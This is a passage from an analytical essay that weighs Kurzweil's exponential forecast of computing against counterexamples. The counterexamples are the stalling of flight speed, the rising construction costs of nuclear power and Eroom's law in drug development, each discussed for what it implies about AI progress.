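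Fisher and Severini (2025) raise a related objection in *Making AI Inevitable*. An S-curve suits quantities with a built-in maximum, such as the percentage of people who use a product. A forecaster who applies it to the long history of technology has to assume that technology has the same kind of limit, and so "the model assumes what it tries to explain". Fisher and Severini say the same scrutiny applies to Kurzweil's exponential.

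Still, the price-performance of computing probably has a limit, and Kurzweil agrees. He estimates from the physics of computation that the limit is trillions of times above the 2012 level. Modis's factor of 14 is fewer than four doublings, while a factor of a trillion is about 40. If price-performance doubles every two years, Modis's limit is less than eight years away and Kurzweil's is about 80. They therefore disagree about how high the limit is, which the logistic equation does not specify.

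### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

Kurzweil's reply to Modis appeared with Modis's chapter. He objects that many of Modis's examples, such as car accidents and GDP, are not information technologies, and that the number of transistors on a chip describes only one stage in the history of computing. His own measure, calculations per second per constant dollar, spans several technologies.

He calls each of these technologies a paradigm. When engineers can improve one no further, another replaces it. Builders of computing machines changed paradigms four times, going from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and finally integrated circuits. In the 1950s, for example, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller, and transistors replaced them.

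*The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on genetics, similarly treats the chip industry's exponential trends as several S-curves added together. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* mentions Kevin Kelly's hypothesis that successive technologies follow an "invariant slope", which he illustrates with magnetic storage.

A chain of S-curves produces an exponential only if it is regular. Suppose each technology has a ceiling r times as high as the previous one's and arrives T years after it. Then the total grows by a factor of r every T years, or about r^(t/T) over t years. The steepness of the individual curves affects how bumpy the path is, but the long-run pace depends on r and T.

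For example, if each generation of technology improves price-performance 100-fold in ten years, five generations fit into 50 years and give a gain of 100⁵ = 10¹⁰, a doubling every 18 months. If one successor arrives ten years late, only four generations fit, and the gain falls to 10⁸, a doubling about every 23 months. Price-performance is then 100 times lower at the end of the period, but each level after the gap is reached only ten years late. If no successor follows the third generation, the gain stops at 10⁶.

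Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, studied transistors per square millimetre on leading chips from 1959 to 2013, using data from Intel and its forerunner Fairchild. A model with six successive S-curves fitted the data better than exponential growth with one change in growth rate, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly grew for at least three. The increases did not steadily shrink, though the gap between the waves' midpoints grew from six years at the start to nine at the end.

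These results support Kurzweil's claim that one S-curve follows another and Modis's claim that there are lulls between them. But Burg and Ausubel's search procedure favoured level stretches, so it may have found sharper plateaus than are needed to fit the data. Density is also only one of the influences on cost.

### Whether the chain can continue

Modis's main objection is that a chain of S-curves may itself form a larger S-curve. Scientists discovered the stable chemical elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In both cases the waves add up to a larger S-curve. The larger curve can level off even if every successor arrives on time. Suppose that the first generation brings a 100-fold improvement and each later one brings half as many doublings as the one before. The factors are 100, 10, 3.2, 1.8 and so on, and their product stays below 100²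 = 10,000, however many generations follow.

Modis uses the lifespan of product generations to locate the present on the larger curve. In his model, generations last longest in the middle of the curve and are shorter towards both ends. If computer models are replaced three times as often as they used to be, the technology is about 87% exhausted. Burg and Ausubel's last wave was their longest, which by this rule would put chip density no further than the middle of its larger curve. Yet they also found that miniaturisation had slowed markedly since 2000, so the rule is too crude to settle how much growth remains.

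Kurzweil dismisses the larger S-curve as irrelevant because he never claimed that the chain goes on forever. This is a fair answer to the claim that a ceiling exists, but it does not show that the ceiling is high. He relies on physics for that. Modis's examples do not show that the ceiling is low, either. The number of stable elements was fixed before anyone started counting, whereas nobody has a comparable count for ways to build a computer. A forecaster who estimated the larger ceiling from the five paradigms so far would be fitting a curve to five early points, so the estimate would be uncertain.

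The next S-curve may also come late or not at all. Modis argues in *There Will Be No Singularity* that slow periods separate one S-curve from the next, and elsewhere he estimates that they last about as long as the growth periods. If ten years of growth alternated with ten-year lulls in the worked example, the gain over 50 years would be a factor of 10⁶ instead of 10¹⁰.

The price record does not support lulls that long, since price-performance doubled in 39 months even in the slowest decade of Nordhaus's post-war data. One reason is that engineers improve many parts of a computer at once, so a lull in one need not halt the rest. When heat stopped clock speeds from rising in the early 2000s, chip makers put several processors on each chip. That kept performance growing, but programmers had to divide each program's work among the processors. If a tenth of a program must run in sequence, no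 number of processors can make the program more than ten times as fast.

In other cases, progress slowed or stopped even though new technologies replaced old ones. Hard drives went through several magnetic technologies, but their price still stopped falling for some years after 2011. Aircraft makers also moved from one type of engine to another, yet flight became a standard example of levelling off.

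Four changes of paradigm are a small sample for predicting the next ones. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough estimate for cases where nothing else is known, puts the chance of another success after n successes in n trials at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After four changes, the chance of a fifth is 5/6, or 83%. A trillionfold improvement would take six more generations of 100-fold each, and the chance of six more successes in a row is 5/11, or about 45%. Kurzweil would reply that we do know something else, because each paradigm provides more powerful tools for developing the next. Buyers also have more reason to pay for an alternative once the old technology stalls. Both are reasons to expect engineers to search hard for a successor, but one may not exist or may not be ready in time.

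The list of paradigms may also reflect hindsight. A historian picks the technologies that succeeded and leaves out those that engineers tried and dropped, so the succession looks more orderly than it did at the time. The boundaries between paradigms are also uncertain. Burg and Ausubel identified six waves, mostly within what Kurzweil counts as the single paradigm of integrated circuits, and they found that a model with two waves also fitted the data better than an exponential.

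This weakens Kurzweil's explanation more than it weakens the record of falling prices, because the prices Nordhaus measured fell regardless of how anyone divides up the technologies behind them. Kurzweil also predicted in 2005 that three-dimensional circuits would follow flat chips, and by 2012 he could point to stacked designs in memory and image sensors. The high-bandwidth memory in current AI chips consists of such stacks, but the processors beside it still have essentially one layer of transistors.

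## Flight after the moon landing

Flight is the critics' favourite example of a technology that levelled off. The first powered aeroplane flew in 1903, and astronauts landed on the Moon 66 years later. But people still cross the Atlantic at about the same speed as in 1960, whereas anyone who expected the earlier pace to continue after the Moon landing would have predicted hypersonic airliners and holidays in orbit by 2000.

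### Speed records since 1903

| Year | Craft | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Wright Flyer (the brothers' own estimate) | 50 |
| 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis, the first official record | 41 |
| 1913 | Deperdussin monoplane | 204 |
| 1923 | Curtiss R2C-1 | 429 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209, propeller | 755 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor, jet | 976 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2, jet | 1,822 |
| 1961 | Vostok 1, first person in orbit | about 28,000 |
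| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A, jet | 3,332 |
| 1967 | X-15, rocket plane launched from a bomber | 7,274 |
| 1969 | Apollo 10, returning from the Moon | 39,897 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71, jet | 3,530 |

Excluding rockets, the airspeed record rose about 86-fold between 1906 and 1976, doubling every 11 years on average. But it had almost stopped rising by 1965. In 1976 the SR-71, an American spy plane, beat the 1965 record of the YF-12A, a closely related plane, by only 6%. No crewed jet has officially beaten the SR-71 in the fifty years since.

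Crewed spacecraft stopped getting faster for a different reason. A capsule returning from the Moon reaches just under Earth's escape velocity, about 11 km/s, regardless of its design. According to NASA, the Orion capsule reached 39 times the speed of sound on its return from the Moon in April 2026, almost the same speed as Apollo 10. To go much faster, astronauts would have to return from somewhere more distant, such as Mars. Uncrewed probes have gone many times faster, mainly by falling towards the Sun.

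Airliner speeds levelled off first, a decade before the moon landing. The DC-3 of the 1930s cruised at about 330 km/h, and the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, at about 900. Apart from Concorde and a short-lived Soviet rival, airliners have cruised at about that speed ever since.

### Forecasts from the speed curve

In 1953, the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the top speed of vehicles against time to convince people that space flight was coming. G. Harry Stine, a former rocket engineer who also wrote science fiction, described the curve in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961). He starts with a runner at 10 mph and a horse at 30, then adds ships, a train that reached 128 mph in 1905, and aeroplanes, which flew at 200 mph in the 1920s and at the speed of sound in 1947.

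According to Stine, Air Force officers used the curve to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity late in 1957 and escape velocity shortly afterwards. Sputnik reached orbit in October 1957, and the Soviet probe Luna 1 escaped Earth's gravity in January 1959. Stine told this story after the launches, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast published in 1953 would be.

Cautious experts made worse forecasts in those years. According to FPRI's *The Space Age That Never Arrived* (2007), Hugh Dryden, who headed the agency that preceded NASA, supposed in 1953 that travel to the Moon was possible within fifty years, but it took only sixteen. Even after Sputnik, the director of a well-known planetarium expected the first crewed rocket in space by 1968 and a trip to the Moon in about 2000. *Look* magazine pooled scientists' opinions in early 1958 and predicted that the first person would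 orbit the Earth between 1970 and 1980, but Yuri Gagarin did so in April 1961.

Stine then extended the curve, which bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale, so he concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982" and worried that this date was too conservative. In effect, he predicted a finite-time singularity in speed. He had noticed that the speed of each kind of vehicle levels off and that a new kind takes over, as Kurzweil later argued for computers. Because the curve required a breakthrough within twenty years, Stine inferred that one was coming.

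Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, a message to a mailing list about future technology, lists Stine's other forecasts. Stine predicted that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces, and that people born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. Sullivan still credits him with foreseeing the exponential growth of computing power. In the 1990s the writer Damien Broderick asked Stine about the predictions, and he reports that Stine did not back down (Broderick, 1996).

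In *STINE*, a 1997 post, Broderick quotes his own explanation that the speed curve failed because it merely joined "four or five quite disparate historical trajectories". He adds that a 100-ton ship at 99.99% of the speed of light would carry more than 220 million megatons of energy. The standard formula gives a figure nearer 150 million, but the difference hardly weakens his point.

Kurzweil's chain of computing technologies also joins several trajectories, so the same complaint could apply to it. Broderick considers this in *Excerpts from The Spike* (2001) but notes that chip companies compete fiercely in a market that pays for the next improvement. Stine could not name a comparable buyer for a vehicle of near-infinite speed.

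Some forecasters checked rising curves against physics. The novelist Robert Heinlein drew human achievement as an ever steeper curve in 1952, according to the fantasy magazine Black Gate, but he listed faster-than-light travel among the things that would not arrive by 2000. More recently, on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly discussed a chart by George Whitesides, then chief executive of Virgin Galactic, that showed top speed rising exponentially for two centuries and then flattening. Whitesides noted that if tenfold increases resumed, people could reach the speed of light by 2060. Kelly called this a "big if" because every proposed way of doing it had obvious weaknesses.

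### Drag, heat and the rocket equation

At a given altitude, air resistance rises roughly with the square of speed and the power needed to overcome it with the cube, so doubling the speed takes about eight times the power. Aircraft can avoid some of this drag by flying higher, where the air is thinner, but above the speed of sound they also create shock waves, which add drag. A large subsonic airliner gets about 17 units of lift for each unit of drag, whereas Concorde got about seven at twice the speed of sound. Concorde therefore needed more than twice as much thrust per tonne to stay in the air.

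Fast aircraft also get hot, because the air in front of them piles up and compresses. Where the air comes to rest against the aircraft, its temperature in kelvins is approximately

T₀ = T · (1 + 0.2 · M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air, about 217 K (−56 °C) in the lower stratosphere, and M is the Mach number, the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At Mach 0.85, a normal cruising speed for an airliner, T₀ is about −25 °C. It is close to 120 °C at Mach 2 and 390 °C at Mach 3.2, and it reaches about 1,900 °C at the X-15's Mach 6.7.

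Concorde's designers stayed near Mach 2 because ordinary aluminium alloys weaken over thousands of hours at temperatures much higher than those at that speed. Lockheed built the SR-71 mostly of titanium, which was expensive and hard to work. Its pilots also had to keep the air entering the engines below 427 °C. Orion's outer surface exceeded 2,200 °C on the way back from the Moon, but its heat shield chars as it protects the crew, which is acceptable for a single return from space but not for daily airline flights.

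Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives a simpler explanation: the last technology, the ramjet, reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and there was too little economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. The first claim is wrong, because ramjets have flown faster than that. The Lockheed X-7, an uncrewed ramjet test vehicle, passed Mach 4 in the 1950s, and NASA's uncrewed X-43A, which used a related engine, reached 10,870 km/h in 2004. The SR-71's engines and materials limited its speed, but engineers knew of ways to go faster. The lack of will therefore explains more of the halt than Astral Codex Ten suggests.

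Rockets escape the air but have to carry all their propellant. The rocket equation gives the amount:

m₀/m₁ = exp(Δv/vₑ)

Here m₀ is the mass of the rocket with full tanks, m₁ its mass with empty tanks, Δv the change in speed, and vₑ the speed of the exhaust. Good hydrogen engines have an exhaust velocity of about 4.4 km/s. Reaching low Earth orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including losses to drag and gravity, so the mass ratio m₀/m₁ is exp(9.4/4.4) ≈ 8.5. Propellant therefore makes up about 88% of the rocket's mass at launch, and the tanks, engines and payload make up the remaining 12%.

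Doubling the change in speed raises the mass ratio to exp(18.8/4.4) ≈ 72, which leaves 1.4% of the initial mass for everything except propellant. Real rockets drop empty stages, which makes such speeds possible, but the total mass still rises exponentially with the speed. Every doubling of Δv squares the mass ratio, so the next would raise it to more than 5,000. Reaching just 1% of the speed of light with this exhaust velocity would take a mass ratio of about 10²⁹⁶, and the observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms. No improvement in tanks or engines could have kept chemical rockets on Stine's curve.

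In the 1960s, American engineers tested nuclear rocket engines in Nevada with an exhaust velocity of about 8 km/s. The faster exhaust would have cut the mass ratio for 18.8 km/s from 72 to about ten. The government cancelled the programme in 1973, when it no longer had a mission that needed such an engine, so the next S-curve never began despite a working prototype.

### What passengers would pay for speed

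London and New York are about 5,600 km apart. At 900 km/h the crossing takes 6.2 hours, ignoring take-off and landing. Doubling the speed saves 3.1 hours, and doubling it again saves another 1.6. Each doubling saves half as much time as the one before, while fuel use, heat and noise increase. Faster aircraft also don't shorten the trip to the airport or the queue at passport control.

Few people would pay for the first of these doublings, which Concorde offered. The plane carried about 100 passengers and burned roughly three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. In 1997, a return ticket on Concorde between New York and London cost $7,995, more than 30 times the cheapest fare on the route. For someone choosing between those two tickets, the time saved cost nearly $1,000 an hour. But many of Concorde's passengers would otherwise have flown first class, so they paid a much smaller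 premium.

The British and French governments spent more than a billion pounds developing Concorde and recovered almost none of it. Airlines had taken options on more than 70 aircraft, but Pan Am and TWA gave theirs up in January 1973, and most of the others followed. The oil crisis made matters worse by sharply raising fuel prices, but it began later that year and cannot explain why the first big customers left. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with British Airways and Air France. British Airways eventually earned an operating profit on its fleet, but only because taxpayers had paid to develop the aircraft. Both airlines retired Concorde in 2003.

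### Apollo's budget and the American supersonic airliner

Apollo's only customer was the US government, which wanted to reach the Moon before the Soviet Union. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4% in 1966 and fell to about 1% by 1975. The decline began three years before the first landing, as the Vietnam War and social programmes competed for the money. In 1970 NASA cancelled the last three planned landings, although it already had most of the hardware, and the last Apollo crew left the Moon in December 1972.

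In 1968, the geophysicist Gordon MacDonald predicted that political will would run out for the Apollo missions but not for weather and communications satellites, as Russell (2018) recounts. He was right about both. Governments and companies used satellite services every day, whereas further moon landings mostly repeated a victory the United States had already won. MacDonald also wrote that a global communication system would allow people to use "giant computer complexes", which predicted the next fifty years far better than Stine's curve did.

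The government also paid for most of the development of the Boeing 2707, an American rival to Concorde. It was to be larger and faster than Concorde, carrying more than 250 passengers at up to Mach 2.7, and airlines reserved over a hundred delivery positions. Opponents argued that the private market should pay for an airliner, and environmental groups warned about noise and damage to the upper atmosphere. Congress ended the funding in March 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype, and Boeing stopped development because it had no public money.

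### Sonic booms

An aircraft flying faster than sound produces a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom all along its route. In 1964, the US aviation authority tested public tolerance of the noise by sending military jets over Oklahoma City to produce about eight booms a day for six months. Most residents said they could live with the noise, but about a quarter said they could not, and thousands complained. Campaigners against the supersonic airliner used the results effectively. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and several other countries had similar rules.

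The ban removed many of the routes on which a fast airliner could have earned money, such as New York to Los Angeles, but it explains only part of the failure. Concorde could still fly the North Atlantic, the busiest long-haul ocean market, which had plenty of rich travellers, yet airlines ordered no more aircraft. Drag and heat made supersonic travel expensive, too few passengers would pay the price, and the ban shrank the market further. Crewed flight to the Moon is a clearer case of political choice, because the rockets worked and the government stopped buying them.

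### What kept improving

Aviation kept improving in other ways. The MIT researcher Arnold Barnett and a colleague estimate that the risk of death fell from about one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. This is a 39-fold improvement, or a halving about every nine years. Safety therefore improved slightly faster after the moon landing than the speed record for jet and propeller aircraft had before it.

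Aircraft also became much cheaper to run. New airliners in 2014 burned about 45% less fuel per passenger-kilometre than those of 1968, mainly because of better engines and wings. Airlines filled more of their seats, and American fares roughly halved in real terms in the four decades after the government stopped regulating them in 1978. Flying is probably much more affordable today than it was in 1970, though no faster.

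The price of reaching orbit fell later and more suddenly. From 1970 to 2000 the average stayed near $18,500 per kilogram, and the American Space Shuttle cost far more than that. SpaceX first landed an orbital booster in 2015 and reused one in 2017. The advertised price of its Falcon 9 is about $2,700 per kilogram, around a seventh of the earlier average. That price may differ from SpaceX's cost, and the figure assumes a full load. Even so, after thirty flat years the price began to fall again once a company found a cheaper method and enough customers to use it.

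### Lunar and supersonic flight in 2026

In April 2026, astronauts flew around the Moon without landing, on a ten-day voyage described in *NASA's Artemis II mission launched four astronauts to the moon* (Drake, 2026). The crew passed the far side on 6 April (NASA, 2026), more than 53 years after the last Apollo mission. Apollo 8 made a similar trip in 1968 but went into lunar orbit, which Artemis II did not.

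In October, NASA (2026) confirmed plans for a docking test in Earth orbit in 2027 and a moon landing in 2028. BOL News' *NASA outlines Artemis III test mission as 2028 moon landing target approaches* reports that some outside experts doubt this schedule, and that China hopes to land its own astronauts by 2030. Rivalry with another country has again helped to restore funding. If NASA keeps to its date, the gap between landings will be 56 years, only ten years shorter than the time from the first aeroplane to the first moon landing.

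No airline has carried passengers faster than sound since Concorde. The American company Boom Supersonic flew a small demonstrator past Mach 1 in January 2025 and is developing an airliner for Mach 1.7, which is slower than Concorde. In June 2025, President Trump ordered the aviation authority to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land and set a noise limit instead. That could remove one obstacle, but a supersonic airliner would still burn extra fuel, and airlines would need passengers willing to pay for it.

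### Top speed and the price of computing

The history of flight weakens one defence of the second premise, Kurzweil's point that physics leaves computing a great deal of room to improve. Airliners settled at about a quarter of the speed that crewed jets had already reached, and governments stopped flying people to the moon even though the flights worked. A trend can stop far below its physical limit when few people will pay for the next step, even if engineers are already testing a successor.

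The comparison has a serious flaw, however, because it sets the top speed of aircraft against the price of computing. The counterpart of top speed in computing is processor clock speed, which stopped rising exponentially in 2004. Computing's price-performance corresponds to the cost of flying a passenger or a kilogram of cargo, which kept falling after aircraft speeds levelled off. The history of flight therefore suggests that computers can keep getting cheaper after clock speeds stall. But fares fell far more slowly than computing costs, so flight does not support the case for rapid exponential growth.

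The physics of flight also differs from that of computing. Going faster takes more energy per kilogram moved, and this energy demand became severe after aircraft speeds had increased 86-fold. Computing price-performance would improve as much in about 13 years if it doubled every two years. For decades, chip makers could make each operation faster, cheaper and less energy-intensive at the same time by shrinking transistors. Cambias (2013), in *Predicting The Future*, notes that technology moved towards "compactness and precision rather than scale and power", and that a science-fiction writer in 1950 who extrapolated the speed of travel would have picked the wrong trend.

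Demand for more computing has also held up better than demand for faster flight. A traveller who reaches New York in three hours gains little from arriving in one and a half, but people who get twice as much computing for their money tend to find more work for it. They used it for payrolls, then video, then AI, and total spending on computers grew even as the price per operation collapsed. Buyers may not always find such uses, but critics who expect computing to stop advancing as flight did need a reason beyond the history of Concorde to think that demand will run out.

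Apollo is a closer match for the recent growth in training compute, which has come mostly from larger budgets. NASA's budget grew more than tenfold between 1960 and 1966, then shrank even though the rockets worked. AI developers have paying customers, which Apollo never had, but they also rely on investors who could stop funding them before the technology reaches any limit.

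## Nuclear power and drug discovery: two trends that reversed

Aircraft stopped getting faster, but flying still got cheaper. In nuclear power and drug discovery, by contrast, costs rose for decades, even though engineers and scientists knew more every year and neither industry had reached a physical limit.

### Reactors that cost more with experience

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Reactors did turn out to be fairly cheap to run. *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009) reports that running costs in France stayed at about three US cents per kilowatt-hour, in 2008 money, from 1984. But construction, which can account for 60–80% of the cost of nuclear electricity, became much more expensive.

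Most studies compare "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if construction took one night. *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) reports that the American figure rose almost 14-fold, from about €600 per kilowatt of capacity for a Florida reactor finished in 1972 to €8,500 for the Shoreham plant in 1989. Those two plants are extremes. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an American rise of about tenfold between the 1960s and the 2000s.

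Planners expected costs to fall as builders gained experience. They usually assume that cost C depends on the total capacity x built so far:

C ∝ x^(−b)

Each doubling of x then lowers the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), known as the learning rate. One international guideline assumes a rate of 6% for advanced reactors. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) estimated the actual rate for 107 American plants at −115%, meaning that each doubling of capacity multiplied the cost by 2.15. Over three doublings, a 6% rate would lower the cost by 17%, while a −115% rate would raise it about tenfold.

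An average over many designs could hide savings within each one, so Eash-Gates and colleagues also looked separately at the four most common standard designs. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest. Plants of the same design were not identical, so this was an imperfect test of whether repetition lowers costs.

Costs rose even in France, where a single state-owned utility, EDF, built 58 reactors to a few standard designs under stable regulation. Grubler found that the cost per kilowatt rose about 3.5-fold between the mid-1970s and the last four reactors, which EDF built mainly in the 1990s. The average construction time doubled from 63 months to 126. Grubler had no costs for individual reactors, so he estimated them by spreading each year's spending over the reactors under construction. The journal version, *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*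 (Grubler 2010), calls the result "negative learning by doing" in its subtitle.

In 2012 the French Court of Auditors published costs for pairs of reactors. Escobar Rangel and Leveque (2015) used these figures in *Revisiting the Cost Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power* to show that costs had risen less than Grubler thought, and that builders did learn from repeating the same model. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel added engineering costs that the auditors had left out, and found that costs rose 2.4-fold between reactors finished in 1980 and those finished in 2000. Grubler's figure of 3.5 is higher partly because it includes interest, which grows when construction takes longer.

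Costs were worse at the next French reactor, Flamanville 3. EDF first expected it to cost about €2,000 per kilowatt. Liu and colleagues report that the Court of Auditors' 2025 review put the overnight cost at more than $10,000 per kilowatt.

### Whether the rise is inherent to nuclear power

In 2016 Jessica Lovering and two colleagues argued that experience in the United States and France had given nuclear power an undeservedly bad reputation. They collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. In many places costs rose far less than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell steadily. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary by the Breakthrough Institute, the think tank where two of the three worked, concludes that "there is no inherent cost escalation trend associated with nuclear technology".

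In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) answered that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs appeared to fall in the modern era. The figures came from South Korea's nuclear utility, and nobody had audited them independently. Koomey and his colleagues also objected to leaving interest out of the costs, because slow construction is one of the main risks of building a reactor. Their complaint that the data were secret no longer holds, since the Breakthrough Institute now offers them for download, but the lack of an audit still matters.

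China is a second possible exception, though independent checks on its costs are also scarce. Liu and colleagues found that construction costs there had halved by the early 2000s and stayed roughly stable afterwards. China replaced imported parts with domestic ones, some of which cost half as much, and its state-owned companies had cheap loans and stable rules. These companies typically finish a reactor in five or six years, about half the time it takes in France or the United States.

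If the South Korean and Chinese figures are even roughly right, rising costs are not inherent to nuclear power. But even the best case on record is modest compared with computing. Halving the price doubles price-performance once, which chip makers have often done in about two years.

### Design, labour, regulation and opposition

Eash-Gates and colleagues used detailed cost accounts for one standard plant to trace the rise in American nuclear construction costs. The reactor design stayed the same between 1976 and 1987, but costs still rose, and 72% of the rise came from indirect costs such as engineering services, supervision and temporary site buildings.

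They then studied the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material inside after an accident. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30% of the increase to research and design changes and about 70% to what happened on site. Interference by safety inspectors and other safety staff accounts for about 30% of the total increase, and other declines in workers' performance, from causes such as low morale and missing materials, account for about 40%.

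These shares depend on judgement, and 30% probably understates the full effect of regulation because safety rules also influenced the designs. The building accounts for only 3–4% of a plant's cost, but the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) presents the 30% as a share of the rise in the cost of whole plants between 1976 and 1988, which the study did not measure.

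The most important design change was meant to make the building safer and simpler. Westinghouse, the American reactor manufacturer, separated the steel shell from the concrete around it so that air could cool the reactor without pumps. The shell then had to stand on its own, so engineers made it five times as thick. The design also allowed cheaper steel and faster assembly, but the extra material and labour cost more than these changes saved.

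Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel that workers at nuclear construction sites installed per hour fell by 40%, and the amount of concrete fell by half. Productivity declined five to six times as fast as in American construction generally. The Institute for Progress cites a 1980 study in which workers lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools and almost six more redoing work. At two recent American sites, workers placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assumed.

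Estimates of the effect of regulation vary widely, partly because they cover different periods. Another study from 1980, also cited by the Institute for Progress, attributed a 176% increase in plant costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s to new rules. The number of regulatory guides rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Many rules changed during construction, so builders had to tear out finished work. Some of the rules were clearly needed, since the designers of early plants had not considered earthquakes.

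Grubler, by contrast, thinks safety played only a small part in France's rising costs. He blames the move to larger reactors and the decision to replace a proven American design with a French one. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel agree that standardisation kept costs down, especially when the same firm built the same model again. They also found that costs rose with the number of nuclear patents, whereas in most industries innovation is supposed to make the product cheaper. This is probably because most nuclear innovation was meant to improve safety.

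None of these studies isolates the effect of public opposition, though it clearly mattered in some cases. Local governments on Long Island refused to cooperate on an evacuation plan for Shoreham, and its owner finished the plant but never ran it commercially. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island strengthened the opposition and brought stricter rules, but Koomey and colleagues note that 40% of American cancellations came before it. In France, protests faded in the late 1970s without changing state policy, and costs rose anyway. Opposition therefore can't fully explain the rise in costs, although the much steeper rise in the United States suggests that politics and changing rules added a great deal.

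### Eroom's law

Drug companies have had a similar experience with research. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and three colleagues reported that the number of new drugs American regulators approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling roughly 80-fold after adjusting for inflation. They called this trend "Eroom's law", after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards.

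They proposed four main causes. The first is the "better than the Beatles" problem. A songwriter would have a hard time if every new song had to beat the Beatles, their records were free and nobody ever tired of them. Drug companies are in this position because old drugs stay effective and become very cheap once their patents expire. A new cholesterol drug has to be better than a pill that costs a few cents a day. Each success therefore makes the next one harder. This isn't true of chips, because people replace old computers even when they are cheap and still work.

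The second cause is the "cautious regulator". In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs are effective as well as safe. Regulators usually tighten the rules after a scandal and seldom loosen them later, so trials get larger and longer.

The third is the tendency to "throw money at it". Research used to pay well, and the first company to sell a new kind of drug could earn a lot, so managers hired more people even when the extra work produced little. The extra spending lowers the number of drugs per dollar without making drugs harder to find.

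The last cause is the "basic research–brute force bias". Companies came to rely on finding a molecule linked to a disease and then testing huge numbers of chemicals against it. Scannell and his colleagues suspect that this works less well than older methods, in which researchers tried fewer compounds but tested them earlier in animals or people. They proposed the four causes for debate and did not calculate how much each contributed to the decline.

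The decline in new drugs per dollar of research spending stopped around 2010. Michael Ringel, Scannell and two colleagues reported a modest recovery in *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020). They credited it partly to better information about the causes of disease, and noted a shift towards rare diseases, where a new drug has fewer existing treatments to compete with. American regulators approved about 24 new drugs a year in the 2000s and about 46 a year from 2015 to 2024, roughly half of them for rare diseases. But annual research spending by members of the main American industry association also doubled between 2010 and 2021, to about $100 billion, so drugs per dollar have recovered only a small part of the 80-fold loss.

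A count of drugs is a crude measure, because a cure for hepatitis C counts the same as a slightly better painkiller. But the average drug would have to improve enormously to make up for an 80-fold fall.

### Cheap sequencing and expensive drugs

Several tools of drug research became much cheaper during the decline. Sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. The cost fell by a factor of about 180,000, halving every 14 months on average, which is faster than the price-performance of computing improved in most decades. It fell about a thousandfold in the four years after 2007, when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once.

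Drugs became more expensive to develop despite other gains that Scannell and his colleagues list. New methods in the 1980s and 1990s let a chemist make about 800 times as many drug-like molecules in a year. The cost of testing a collection of chemicals against a protein fell about tenfold from the mid-1990s.

One reason is that these tools affect only part of the work. Suppose that finding a promising molecule takes a third of the cost of a new drug and trials take the rest. Even if the first step became free, a billion dollars would buy only 1.5 times as many drugs. Trials remain slow and expensive because researchers have to wait for patients to get better or worse.

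About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials also fail. If a laboratory test poorly predicts what happens in patients, making it cheaper to run mostly produces more candidates that fail later. Scannell and Jim Bosley modelled this in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016) and found that raising the correlation between a test and the outcome in patients by 0.1 could help as much as screening ten or even a hundred times as many compounds.

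This is a problem for the third premise, that cheap enough computing produces superhuman intelligence. Computing is an input to AI, as sequencing is to drug research, and a cheaper input may leave the hardest step as hard as before. So far AI looks different, because the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen even faster than the price of computing. But such a score is much easier to check than a drug's effect on patients, so AI may resemble drug research more closely in work that depends on slow experiments.

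### How slowly most technologies improve

Vaclav Smil, a Canadian scientist who writes about energy and the history of technology, thinks chips have given people false expectations about other technologies. In *Moore's Curse*, a 2015 essay for *IEEE Spectrum*, he compares chips with the technologies that supply food, energy, materials and transport, most of which improve by 1.5–3% a year. The table lists some of his rates and how long each would take to double performance or, for steel, to halve energy use.

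| Technology | Change per year | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of steam turbines, 20th century | 1.5% | 47 years |
| Energy needed per tonne of steel, 1950–2010 | −1.7% | 40 years |
| American corn yields since 1950 | 2% | 35 years |
| Fuel economy of new American cars, 1973–2014 | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Light per watt from indoor lamps, 1881–2014 | 2.6% | 27 years |
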